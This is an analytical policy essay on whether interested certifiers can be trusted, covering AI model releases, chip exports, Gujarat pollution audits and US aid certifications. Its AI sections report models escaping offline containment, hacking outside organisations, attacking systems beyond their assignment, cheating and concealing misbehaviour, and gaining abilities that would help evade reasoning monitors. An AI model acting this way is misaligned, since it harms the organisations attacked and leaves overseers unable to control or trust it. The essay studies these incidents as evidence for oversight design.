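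The evidence for lifting the order is just as hard to match to a condition. The new filter flags more harmless programming work than the old one, and its published success rate covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what the government needed Anthropic to fix.

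Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He said the aims were agreement across the government and American leadership in AI, neither of which could be checked by later tests of the model.

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A government could then announce in advance that it will suspend a model if a bypass scores above a certain level. Scoring would still require judgement, and the companies drafting the scale would have their own products scored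 on it.

### Vetting the users

If safeguards can't be perfect, a developer can reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for people it trusts. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI agreed on 26 June to restrict the model. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos 5, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). That release went to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when Fable 5 returned.

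OpenAI set up the access tiers for Astra itself. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers got access for that work first, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, so a user's access can change after the first check.

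Vetting works best for established organisations, which have a registered address, a known security team and a reputation to lose. Vetting can show who opened an account, but not who is using it or why. A request to find flaws in hospital software may come from the hospital's own security staff or from someone who has stolen their password, and the logs could look identical at first.

Biology has the same difficulty, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may ask the same question about a virus. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra trained without the usual refusals in biology, which is in effect a vetted tier of one known institution. A tier for thousands of laboratories would have to rely on each one to supervise its own staff, much as chip exporters rely on data-centre operators to screen tenants.

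Usage logs can reveal misuse after access begins, if someone keeps them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it says has real drawbacks with customers. If it deletes the data after 30 days, an auditor who comes every six months, the interval in the Palestinian aid law, can examine data from only about a sixth of that period.

Stricter monitoring also stops honest work. Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI's monitors may wrongly flag and halt a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. Developers have a commercial reason to loosen their monitors over time, because false alarms annoy paying customers while missed attacks mostly harm third parties.

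### Security, containment and what outsiders could see

Checking conditions on the developer requires the deepest access, because the relevant facts are inside its own systems. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the handling of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot from an environment meant to be offline. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If OpenAI had certified the day before that its agents couldn't reach the internet, the certificate would have been false, although the signer might have had good reason to believe it.

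Often only the developer can discover such a breach. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before announcing in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. The fact that a developer has reported no breach is therefore poor evidence that its models were contained. Outside testers can have the same problem. UK AISI identified 19 incidents during a cyber evaluation with live internet access, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and has since changed its test security.

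UK AISI's work on Astra shows how much a capable government tester can learn from outside. AISI examined whether the model could escape monitors that read its written reasoning. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with problems that take people under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions on what its reasoning should contain in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent. Both abilities would help a model hide its intentions.

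UK AISI had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent on long tasks with tools. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing. UK AISI did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. An official could cite these findings as a reason for caution, but could not use them to certify that monitoring works.

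METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less of this, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then behaved much better in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor. It may be better behaved, better at hiding misbehaviour, or some of both. METR thinks telling these apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

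### Developers as certifiers of their own releases

For most releases the developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether the results are good enough. The record of 2026 only partly supports the charge that developers certify whatever suits them.

Companies do not always interpret capability thresholds in their own favour. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. One route to that level requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a company looking for an excuse could have argued over "many", "hardened" and "critical". It could also have cited an outside result. The security firm Irregular found large gains on easier challenges, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none in the most difficult category,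 Elite.

In the same document of 1 September, however, OpenAI found that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That finding allowed the release, which began two days later. Outsiders can confirm the capability by rerunning the attacks, and admitting to it also advertises a powerful product. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI, which made that judgement, gained from the release.

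The results also depended on the choice of tests. In simulated tasks modelled on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked systems outside its assignment 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In different simulations, UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings of this sort, although the system card described them. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

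In biology, OpenAI decided that Astra fell short of Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. OpenAI set those thresholds itself after surveying 14 outside experts, and it admits that three were difficult to set. It also decided to replace two of its three earlier tests, but keeping them would not have changed the finding, because Astra scored 0 per cent on one, where the threshold was 30, and 11 per cent on the other, where it was 90.

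The best evidence against the charge is OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Nobody outside the company had to force the decision, and it left OpenAI without the new model just before its developer conference.

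Even so, outsiders can't use the episode to predict what OpenAI will do next time. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. OpenAI also kept its place in the market, because it could go on selling the previous Astra. And the decision followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another one would have been especially damaging.

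Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its commitments. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it dropped a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A certifier that can rewrite a condition can avoid breaching it without making a false certification. But on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Dario Amodei described "costly delays" and said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

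Anthropic's pause is hard to reconcile with the view that the company simply certifies whatever is profitable. But Anthropic chose when the pause began and what it covers, and smaller-scale research continues (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, too late to affect the price at which it sold its shares. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough and wants the law to require outside testing.

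### Closed and published weights

The November 2026 BIS rule removed the US export control on closed model weights, as Holland & Knight notes. BIS had never enforced the control, so little changed in practice. The government suspended Fable 5 in June without enforcing the control, so removing it may not prevent another such order. But a developer that sends its weights to a data centre abroad no longer faces a standing licence requirement for the weights, even if the chips that run them need a licence.

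While the weights stay closed, a developer can keep vetting users, updating filters and reading logs. Once they are published, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or any logs, and train it further until it stops refusing. The only condition that could still hold is that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and tests support that claim less well than any other. The claim can also turn out to be false a year later, when someone finds a better way to prompt or train the model.

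## Why a certifier who gains from release may certify falsely

Most of the signers described so far gain when the chips ship or the model launches. That suggests a simple argument against relying on them:

1. The certifier gains from release.
2. The condition leaves room for judgement.
3. The certifier controls most of the evidence.
4. Outsiders seldom discover that a certificate is false, and the signer seldom suffers when they do.
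5. A reader therefore learns little from the certificate.

The argument needs all four premises. An operator that wants the rent has little room to certify falsely if an outsider can quickly check the condition, and a vague condition does little harm if the certifier has no stake in whether it is found to be met. Each premise is also open to serious objections.

### Where the argument could fail

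A certifier can gain from refusing as well as from signing. A supplier that turns away a doubtful buyer is easier to believe when it later vouches for another. The economist Rasmusen makes the related point that biased parties who collect and pass on information through an intermediary do best when they can't secretly pass their bias on to it. A chip exporter that wants BIS to believe its auditor should therefore prefer one it can't influence. OpenAI may have earned some of the credibility that comes from refusing when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a sale brings in money now, while the reward for refusing comes later, and only to a certifier who expects to sign again. That reward has little value to a broker arranging one very large shipment or a minister about to leave office.

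Room for judgement matters less if signers use it conscientiously. Engineers, lawyers and accountants learn the conventional readings of vague terms, and their colleagues may notice when they stray from them. Many people also dislike lying, and experiments cited in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) suggest that people are averse to it even when it has no other downside for them. These norms probably prevent outright lies better than they prevent convenient readings. A compliance officer who would never write 700 when the log shows 3,000 may sincerely conclude that ten Chinese tenants with 700 chips each are ten separate customers, all within the limit.

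The certifier never fully controls the evidence. Technicians know which racks a tenant uses, and tenants and rivals keep their own records. ByteDance's access to chips in Norway, for example, became public. But leaks like this usually come after the chips have shipped.

Economists also have a theoretical reason to expect disclosure, called unravelling, which Asseyer and Weksler trace to papers published between 1978 and 1981. Suppose operators can prove at no cost how many of their chips restricted companies use. An operator with no restricted tenants will publish the proof. BIS then knows that every silent operator has some, so operators with only a few publish too, to set themselves apart. This continues until only the operators with the most restricted use are silent, and BIS can work out why. The argument fails if proof is expensive, or if some operators have an innocent reason for silence,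 such as a confidentiality clause. The November 2026 rule gets much the same result by law, through its presumption about missing customer information.

Reputation and liability are usually cited as the checks on false certification, but they do not always work. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, a law review article on certification, legal scholars usually assert that concern for reputation makes certifiers who do repeat business almost infallible. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) gives the downfall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of how ruinous losing a reputation can be. But it also describes how neither reputation nor liability worked well for American credit rating agencies, which grade investments by their risk of default. The agencies gave their top grade to many products that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. They had won most of the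 lawsuits against them, partly by arguing that ratings are free speech.

Exporters have less protection, because lying to BIS is illegal and the guilty plea in the Super Micro case shows that prosecutors do bring cases. But BIS has few investigators, and some of them spent months on Megaspeed. Political certifiers are safer still, and no president received a legal penalty for the disputed American certifications on El Salvador and Pakistan in the 1980s.

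Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a reader who knows that a certifier is biased can discount its signature. How informative the signature remains depends on how often the certifier signs when the condition is met and how often it signs when it isn't.

### When it pays to sign

A small model shows how far the certifier's interests can diverge from everyone else's. Let q be the probability, on the available evidence, that the condition is met. Release brings a benefit G if the condition is met and does harm H if it isn't. Release is worthwhile on average when qG exceeds (1 − q)H, or equivalently when q exceeds H/(G + H). Suppose misuse of the 10,000 chips in the running example would do nine times as much harm as their lawful use does good. If we set G = 1, then H = 9. BIS should therefore release the chips only if it is more than 90 per cent sure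 that the condition is met.

The certifier gains b from release whether or not the condition is met. If the certificate is false, outsiders expose it with probability x, and the certifier then suffers a loss L from fines, lost business and disgrace. The certifier therefore signs when b exceeds (1 − q)xL, where q is the probability that the condition is met. The formula leaves out the benefit G and the harm H because they go to other people.

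Now let b = 1, x = 0.1 and L = 5. Signing a certificate that is sure to be false then carries an expected loss of only 0.5, half the gain, so the certifier signs regardless of the evidence. Once xL is larger than b, the certifier signs only if q exceeds 1 − b/(xL). That threshold equals the right one, 0.9, when xL is 10.

| Chance of exposure, x | Penalty, L | Expected penalty for a false certificate, xL | The certifier signs if q exceeds |
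|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Signs at any q |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.98 |

Better detection alone can't solve the problem if the penalty is small. With a penalty of L = 5, the certifier still signs too readily even when detection is certain. If detection stays at one case in ten, the penalty has to be 100 times the gain, or $4 billion for the supplier that would earn $40 million on the sale.

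Penalties can also be too high. With an expected penalty of 50, the certifier refuses to certify whenever q is between 0.9 and 0.98, although BIS should release the chips in all those cases. Lowering the certifier's gain works as well as raising the penalty, because only their ratio matters. If the certifier gained a tenth as much from the sale, an expected penalty of 1 would be enough.

Conscience can add to the penalty. If signing a false certificate troubles the certifier as much as losing the whole gain would, the expected cost in the first row of the table rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The certifier then signs only if q exceeds one third. This threshold is an improvement but is still far below 0.9.

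We can also use the model to work out when a certifier gains more by not checking. Suppose q, the probability that the condition is met, is 0.6, the expected penalty for a false certificate is 2, and a free check would reveal the truth. A certifier that checks will sign in the 60 per cent of cases where the condition is met, for an average gain of 0.6. A certifier that signs without checking does worse. It always gains 1, but 40 per cent of its certificates are false, so it loses an average of 0.8 in penalties and is left with 0.2.

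But suppose the law punishes signers less if they didn't know the certification was false, so their expected penalty is only 0.5. Signing without checking then earns 0.8 on average, while checking still earns 0.6. A penalty that depends on knowledge can therefore make it more profitable not to check, even when checking costs nothing.

The certifier has even less reason to find out the facts if doing so takes money or effort. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies a sender who must acquire information, which usually takes money or effort, before advising someone else. Such a sender has no reason to spend either on facts it would then prefer to withhold.

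### What a reader learns from a signature

Suppose that 60 of every 100 applications meet the condition. A careful certifier signs 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, which makes 54 true certificates and 4 false ones. A reader who sees its signature can be 93 per cent confident that the application meets the condition (54 out of 58). A lenient certifier signs all 60 applications that meet the condition and 80 per cent of those that don't, or 32. Its signature raises the reader's confidence only from 60 to 65 per cent (60 out of 92).

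| Certifier | Signs if the condition is met | Signs if it isn't | Reader's confidence after a signature | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| Lenient | 100% | 80% | 65% | 0% |

If release requires 90 per cent confidence that an application is good, the careful certifier's signature meets that standard but the lenient one's doesn't. A certifier that signs every good application can sign at most one in six of the bad ones and still meet it.

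A lenient certifier's refusals, on the other hand, are excellent evidence that an application is bad. The certifier turns down only 8 applications in 100, and all 8 are bad. OpenAI's admission that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity was convincing partly for the same reason.

Extra signatures from interested parties add less assurance than they seem to. Even if the certifiers' judgements were independent, a reader would need signatures from nine lenient certifiers to be 90 per cent confident. Their judgements are rarely independent in practice. In the running example, the supplier and the BIS official both rely on what the operator tells them, so the three signatures together provide little more evidence than one would.

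### Biased experts, certifiers and rating agencies

Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a receiver must act on a report from a better-informed sender who wants a different outcome. They found that the sender reports only a range within which the truth lies, and that the receiver learns more when their interests are closer.

Their model's standard example shows why. Suppose that a data centre's reliability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that BIS wants to approve exactly that fraction of the chips requested. The operator always wants the approved fraction to be 0.1 higher. If BIS believed exact figures, an operator at 0.5 would report 0.6, so BIS can't believe them.

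BIS can, however, believe a report of "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). It responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An operator at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Operators therefore prefer to report "low" if they are below 0.3 and "high" if they are above it. If the operator wanted only 0.05 more than BIS did, it could credibly report three grades. If the operator wanted 0.25 more, BIS could learn nothing from its report. Pass or fail may thus be the most detailed report that a certifier with a stake in the result can make credibly.

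Senders lose nothing by lying in that model. Kartik adds a loss that grows with the size of the lie and may come from random checks, the work of falsifying records or conscience. Senders exaggerate less when a lie of a given size brings a larger loss, but almost every sender still exaggerates a little, however large the loss. Receivers who understand this mark every report down, so senders don't fool them on average. This hurts honest senders. If BIS expects operators to overstate their reliability by 0.1, it will treat an operator that truthfully reports 0.7 as a 0.6.

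A certifier can also reveal very little without lying. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) considers intermediaries that discover what a seller knows and then choose how much of it to disclose. In many settings, a monopoly certifier does best by disclosing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers grade, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which issues pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. Likewise, a pass on the chip limit would look the same whether restricted companies used 10 chips or 750.

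Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Bolton and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about credit ratings in a 2012 *Journal of Finance* paper. In their model, a rating agency sets a fee, examines an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, so the agency earns nothing from an unfavorable one. If the agency inflates the rating, investors find out only when the investment defaults, and the agency then loses its future profits.

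An agency therefore inflates a rating whenever the fee is larger than the expected loss of reputation. Suppose that the agency's warning signs are right 80 per cent of the time and that bad investments default 25 per cent of the time. An inflated rating then leads to exposure in 20 per cent of cases, so inflating is profitable if the fee is more than a fifth of the future profits the agency would lose. This is the signing model with the fee as b and the lost profits as L.

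A second agency can make matters worse, because an issuer can ask both for a rating and publish only the better one. This works on investors Bolton and colleagues call "trusting", who take ratings at face value and don't ask why an issuer published only one. Lizzeri's result differs partly because his certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose, which rating agencies don't do.

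Several studies that Bolton and colleagues cite fit their model. One found that 98.6 per cent of the top-rated portions of collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of loans and bonds) it examined between 1997 and 2007 failed to meet the agencies' own reported standard for that rating. Another found that ratings of corporate bonds rose as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Mortgage securities from large issuers also did worse than those from small ones during the boom of 2004 to 2006, as one would expect if agencies were more generous to their best customers.

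The conditions for inflated ratings are partly present in the chip trade. A BIS official with no time to verify the paperwork is in much the same position as a trusting investor, and a supplier that can commission several ownership checks may submit only the most favourable. Bolton and colleagues expect more inflation in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. But a boom may have the opposite effect on chipmakers, because a chipmaker with a queue of buyers gains little from certifying any one of them (b is small). The operator has more to gain if a single tenant provides most of its revenue.

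### The Gujarat pollution audits

Those signing rates were invented, but economists have measured something similar in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a different arrangement, run jointly with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010.

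The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

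The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, at an average reported price of 24,000 rupees. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Under the old system the audits were almost useless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Among the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Plants aiming to stay just inside the limit would have produced the same cluster in both sets. Auditors had evidently made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

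The results for all pollutants together make it possible to estimate what a pass was worth under each system.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Largest possible share of the auditors' passes that were true | 66% | 92% |

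The last row is the first row divided by the second, before rounding. This assumes that auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit. The results are close to the 65 and 93 per cent for the invented certifiers. The new system made a false pass about 80 per cent less likely, but some auditors still cheated. Under it, 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

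Better auditors alone don't explain the change, because fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This is some evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues cite from earlier research, that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. That involvement may well bias them, but they became much more accurate under a different contract.

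More accurate audits also reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the package produced the results, because the researchers introduced most of it at once. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers didn't assign them at random. About 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and the people checking them might start to collude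 over a longer period, and that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The experiment is a much better analogy for some conditions on AI chips than for others. An inspector can count chips again two weeks later, just as an engineer can repeat a pollution reading. But two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a loan gives a Chinese lender control of a tenant, so a mismatch would not prove that either had cheated. The arrangement also depended on a regulator willing to have auditors assigned and checked. If the certifier who gains from release is the government itself, no higher authority can assign someone else to sign.

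### Six ways to game a certificate

False and misleading certificates come about in six main ways, and most of them leave the signer with something true to say.

| Method | How it might work at the site in the running example | What remains true |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining the condition | The operator counts ten Chinese tenants separately | No single tenant exceeds the limit |
| Choosing the evidence | The supplier commissions three ownership checks and submits the only one that found no link to China | That check found no link |
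| Not looking | The operator never asks who owns its largest tenant | It knows of no breach |
| Timing the certificate | The operator signs on 31 March, and the restricted tenants move in on 1 April | The site was within the limit on the day |
| Using exceptions | A tenant that also trains language models describes its cluster as a recommender system | The rule exempts recommender systems |
| Staging by the recipient | The operator fills empty racks with dummy servers before an inspection | The inspector saw the right number of labels |

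Redefinition and exceptions protect the signer by making it hard to prove the certificate false. In the signing model, they lower x even if everyone can see the facts. In Gujarat, some plants that submitted no audit claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them. Plants with a valid claim were following the rules, but outsiders may struggle to tell honest from dishonest uses of an exception.

Choosing the evidence works best when several defensible measurements exist, as with METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who sees only the most convenient figure can't tell that the signer chose it after the results came in. Not looking for evidence costs even less, and the low price of audits in Gujarat suggests that this was common there. Not looking mainly lowers L, because the law is usually more lenient with people who didn't know that what they signed was false.

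When a condition must hold all year but the check covers only one day, the party being checked can comply just for that day. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the visit and switch them off afterwards. The auditor's reading would then have been accurate but a poor guide to the plant's normal emissions.

Staging, unlike the other methods, may deceive the certifier too, as it allegedly deceived Super Micro's own compliance staff. But a certifier that gains from release is easier to deceive. A supplier that opens a few boxes at random may lose the sale, so it has less reason to check than an auditor who earns the same fee whatever the result.

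A rule against one way of gaming certification can push people towards another. The November rule made not asking risky, so an operator with something to hide now has more reason to prepare convincing false files. An exact numerical limit leaves little room for redefinition, but everyone knows which number to report. If many operators reported that restricted companies used between 740 and 757 chips, BIS would have good reason to suspect that the figures were invented, as in Gujarat.

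## Certification in foreign aid

Foreign aid has the longest record of officials certifying conditions on something they want to release. Since the mid-1970s, American law has required presidents to cut aid to governments that grossly violate human rights, but it allows exceptions (Trisko Darden, *Aiding and Abetting*). When Congress has distrusted a president's use of those exceptions, it has often set conditions for a single country and required the President or the Secretary of State to certify in writing that they are met. These officials have usually had a war effort, an alliance or a trading relationship to protect.

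### El Salvador, 1982 to 1983

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration was arming El Salvador's government against left-wing guerrillas, whom it saw as an instrument of Cuba and the Soviet Union. Salvadoran soldiers, police and right-wing death squads were murdering civilians. In *Public Law 97-113* (1981), the U.S. Congress allowed military aid to continue only if the President certified within 30 days, and every 180 days after that, that the Salvadoran government met four conditions. It had to be "making a concerted and significant effort" to respect human rights, "achieving substantial control" over its armed forces to end their torture and murder of civilians, making continued progress on economic and political reform, and committed to early free elections. Without this certification, the President had to suspend deliveries at once and withdraw American military trainers.

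Most of this wording describes effort or progress rather than results. Reagan signed the first certificate on 28 January 1982, and Secretary of State George Shultz signed the later ones. Thomas Enders, the official who defended the first certificate before Congress, said the law did not require an end to human rights problems but that the situation "demands progress". This was a fair reading, and it made the choice of evidence very important.

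Much of the evidence came from the American embassy's weekly tallies of political killings, known as "grim grams". Embassy staff took the figures from Salvadoran newspapers, whose reporters could not reach some areas. The embassy admitted these flaws and said its data showed trends rather than accurate body counts, according to the Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador, which reviewed the State Department's conduct in 1993. Human rights groups counted more deaths and blamed government forces for more of them, but their figures also fell in the first half of 1982. Administration witnesses cited the decline at every hearing.

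Whether political killings of civilians had declined depended on the starting point. The CIA's *El Salvador* (1983), a secret assessment by several intelligence agencies, gave the embassy's monthly averages for these killings. The table also includes a figure for early 1982, calculated from those averages.

| Period | Political killings a month | Change from then to January–June 1983 (178 a month) |
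|---|---|---|
| January–June 1982 | 274 | 35% lower |
| July–December 1982 | 160 | 11% higher |
| All of 1982 | 217 | 18% lower |

Certificates were due every six months, so the obvious comparison was with the previous six months, when fewer people had died. The assessment reported the increase in deaths but still described a "trend toward improvement", because the figure was below the 1982 average. It called progress in controlling the armed forces and in prosecuting the killers of six Americans "marginal at best", and said hard information about the armed forces was scarce because American officials lacked access. The assessment is dated 13 July 1983, and Shultz certified again that month.

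The El Mozote massacre shows how a certifier's reluctance to find a violation can weaken its investigation. Salvadoran soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at El Mozote in December 1981, and American newspapers reported it on the eve of the first certificate. Enders told Congress that there was "no evidence to confirm" the reports. By the summer certificate, the wording had become "no evidence to support" them, which the panel calls clearly incorrect. Exhumations in 1992 proved that the massacre had happened. The panel found that nobody had intentionally lied to Congress. Officials believed, and wanted to believe, that the guerrillas had planted the story to block the certificate, so they did not investigate as vigorously as they should have.

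Congress also had a political interest in these certificates. One member who opposed the aid told the panel that his colleagues had devised the requirement and "knew that the Administration would certify, no matter what". Opponents lacked the votes to stop the aid, and the requirement let undecided members demand better behaviour without being blamed for abandoning an ally. Congress turned down chances to decide for itself. *El Salvador* (Storrs, 1983), a briefing for Congress, notes that a committee removed a congressional veto over certificates from the original proposal. In 1984 the House voted 287 to 128 against requiring Congress to approve each certificate (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 622*). It then voted 212 to 208 for a version that asked the President to find progress on only six of seven objectives (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 623*).

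Still, the requirement had some force. Right-wing death squads became more active again in late 1983, and on 30 November Reagan blocked a bill that would have extended the conditions. Storrs reports that Shultz was then quoted as saying it would have been "very difficult" to certify in January. The administration would have had little reason to end the conditions if it had been comfortable certifying regardless of the facts.

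Congress had more success when it required a specific outcome. *Public Law 97-233* (1982) had added the case of John Sullivan, a missing journalist, to the certificates, and *Public Law 98-53* (1983) had added that of Michael Kline, an American killed in October 1982, but both laws required only "all reasonable steps" to investigate. For fiscal year 1984 Congress instead held back 30 per cent of military aid until a Salvadoran court reached a verdict on the murder of four American churchwomen. A jury convicted five former national guardsmen in May 1984. Other pressure may have contributed, but officials could not have certified that the condition was met without a verdict.

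### Pakistan's bomb

The 1981 law that set conditions on aid to El Salvador also let the President exempt Pakistan from a ban on aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology, if he judged that helping Pakistan was in the national interest. Soviet troops had occupied neighbouring Afghanistan, and the United States was sending weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan.

Congress added a stricter test in the *International Security and Development Cooperation Act of 1985*. Under its Pressler Amendment, aid and arms sales to Pakistan could continue only if the President certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would acquire one. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this every year from 1985 to 1989, while evidence of a weapons programme accumulated. In 1987,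 for example, American agents arrested a man for trying to buy steel used in uranium-enrichment centrifuges and ship it to Pakistan.

The certificates depended on a narrow reading of "possess". A country that has enriched uranium, a tested trigger and a finished design, but has not assembled a device, arguably does not possess one. The White House maintained that the law covered possession, not capability. The wording supported that reading, but it meant that Pakistan could still qualify when only a brief assembly step remained. The other half of the certificate was a forecast of the effect of aid, which nobody could disprove at the time.

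In October 1990 Bush declined to certify. Most aid stopped, and the United States withheld F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had already paid. By then intelligence agencies believed that Pakistan was closer to a working weapon. But Washington also needed Pakistan much less, because the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. Since the evidence about the weapon and the American need for Pakistan changed at about the same time, it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

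Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Five years of lenient certification may have given it time to build them, or aid may have restrained Pakistan, in which case refusing it gave up the main means of influence. Either way, the refusal came too late to prevent Pakistan from becoming able to build them.

### Drugs, Mexico and Colombia

From 1986, Congress required the President to certify each year whether each country that was a major source of illegal drugs, or a major route for them, had "cooperated fully" with the United States or taken adequate steps of its own. A country that failed lost most US aid, although anti-drug and humanitarian aid could continue. The President could also keep aiding an uncooperative country by certifying that vital national interests required it.

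In February 1997 Mexico arrested its own top anti-drug official, General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, on charges of protecting a leading trafficker. The White House drug policy director had publicly praised the general's integrity weeks earlier. President Clinton still certified at the end of the month that Mexico was cooperating fully. The "cooperated fully" standard gave no way to decide whether the arrest showed Mexico's determination, as the administration could argue, or showed that traffickers had bought the man running the programme, as critics argued.

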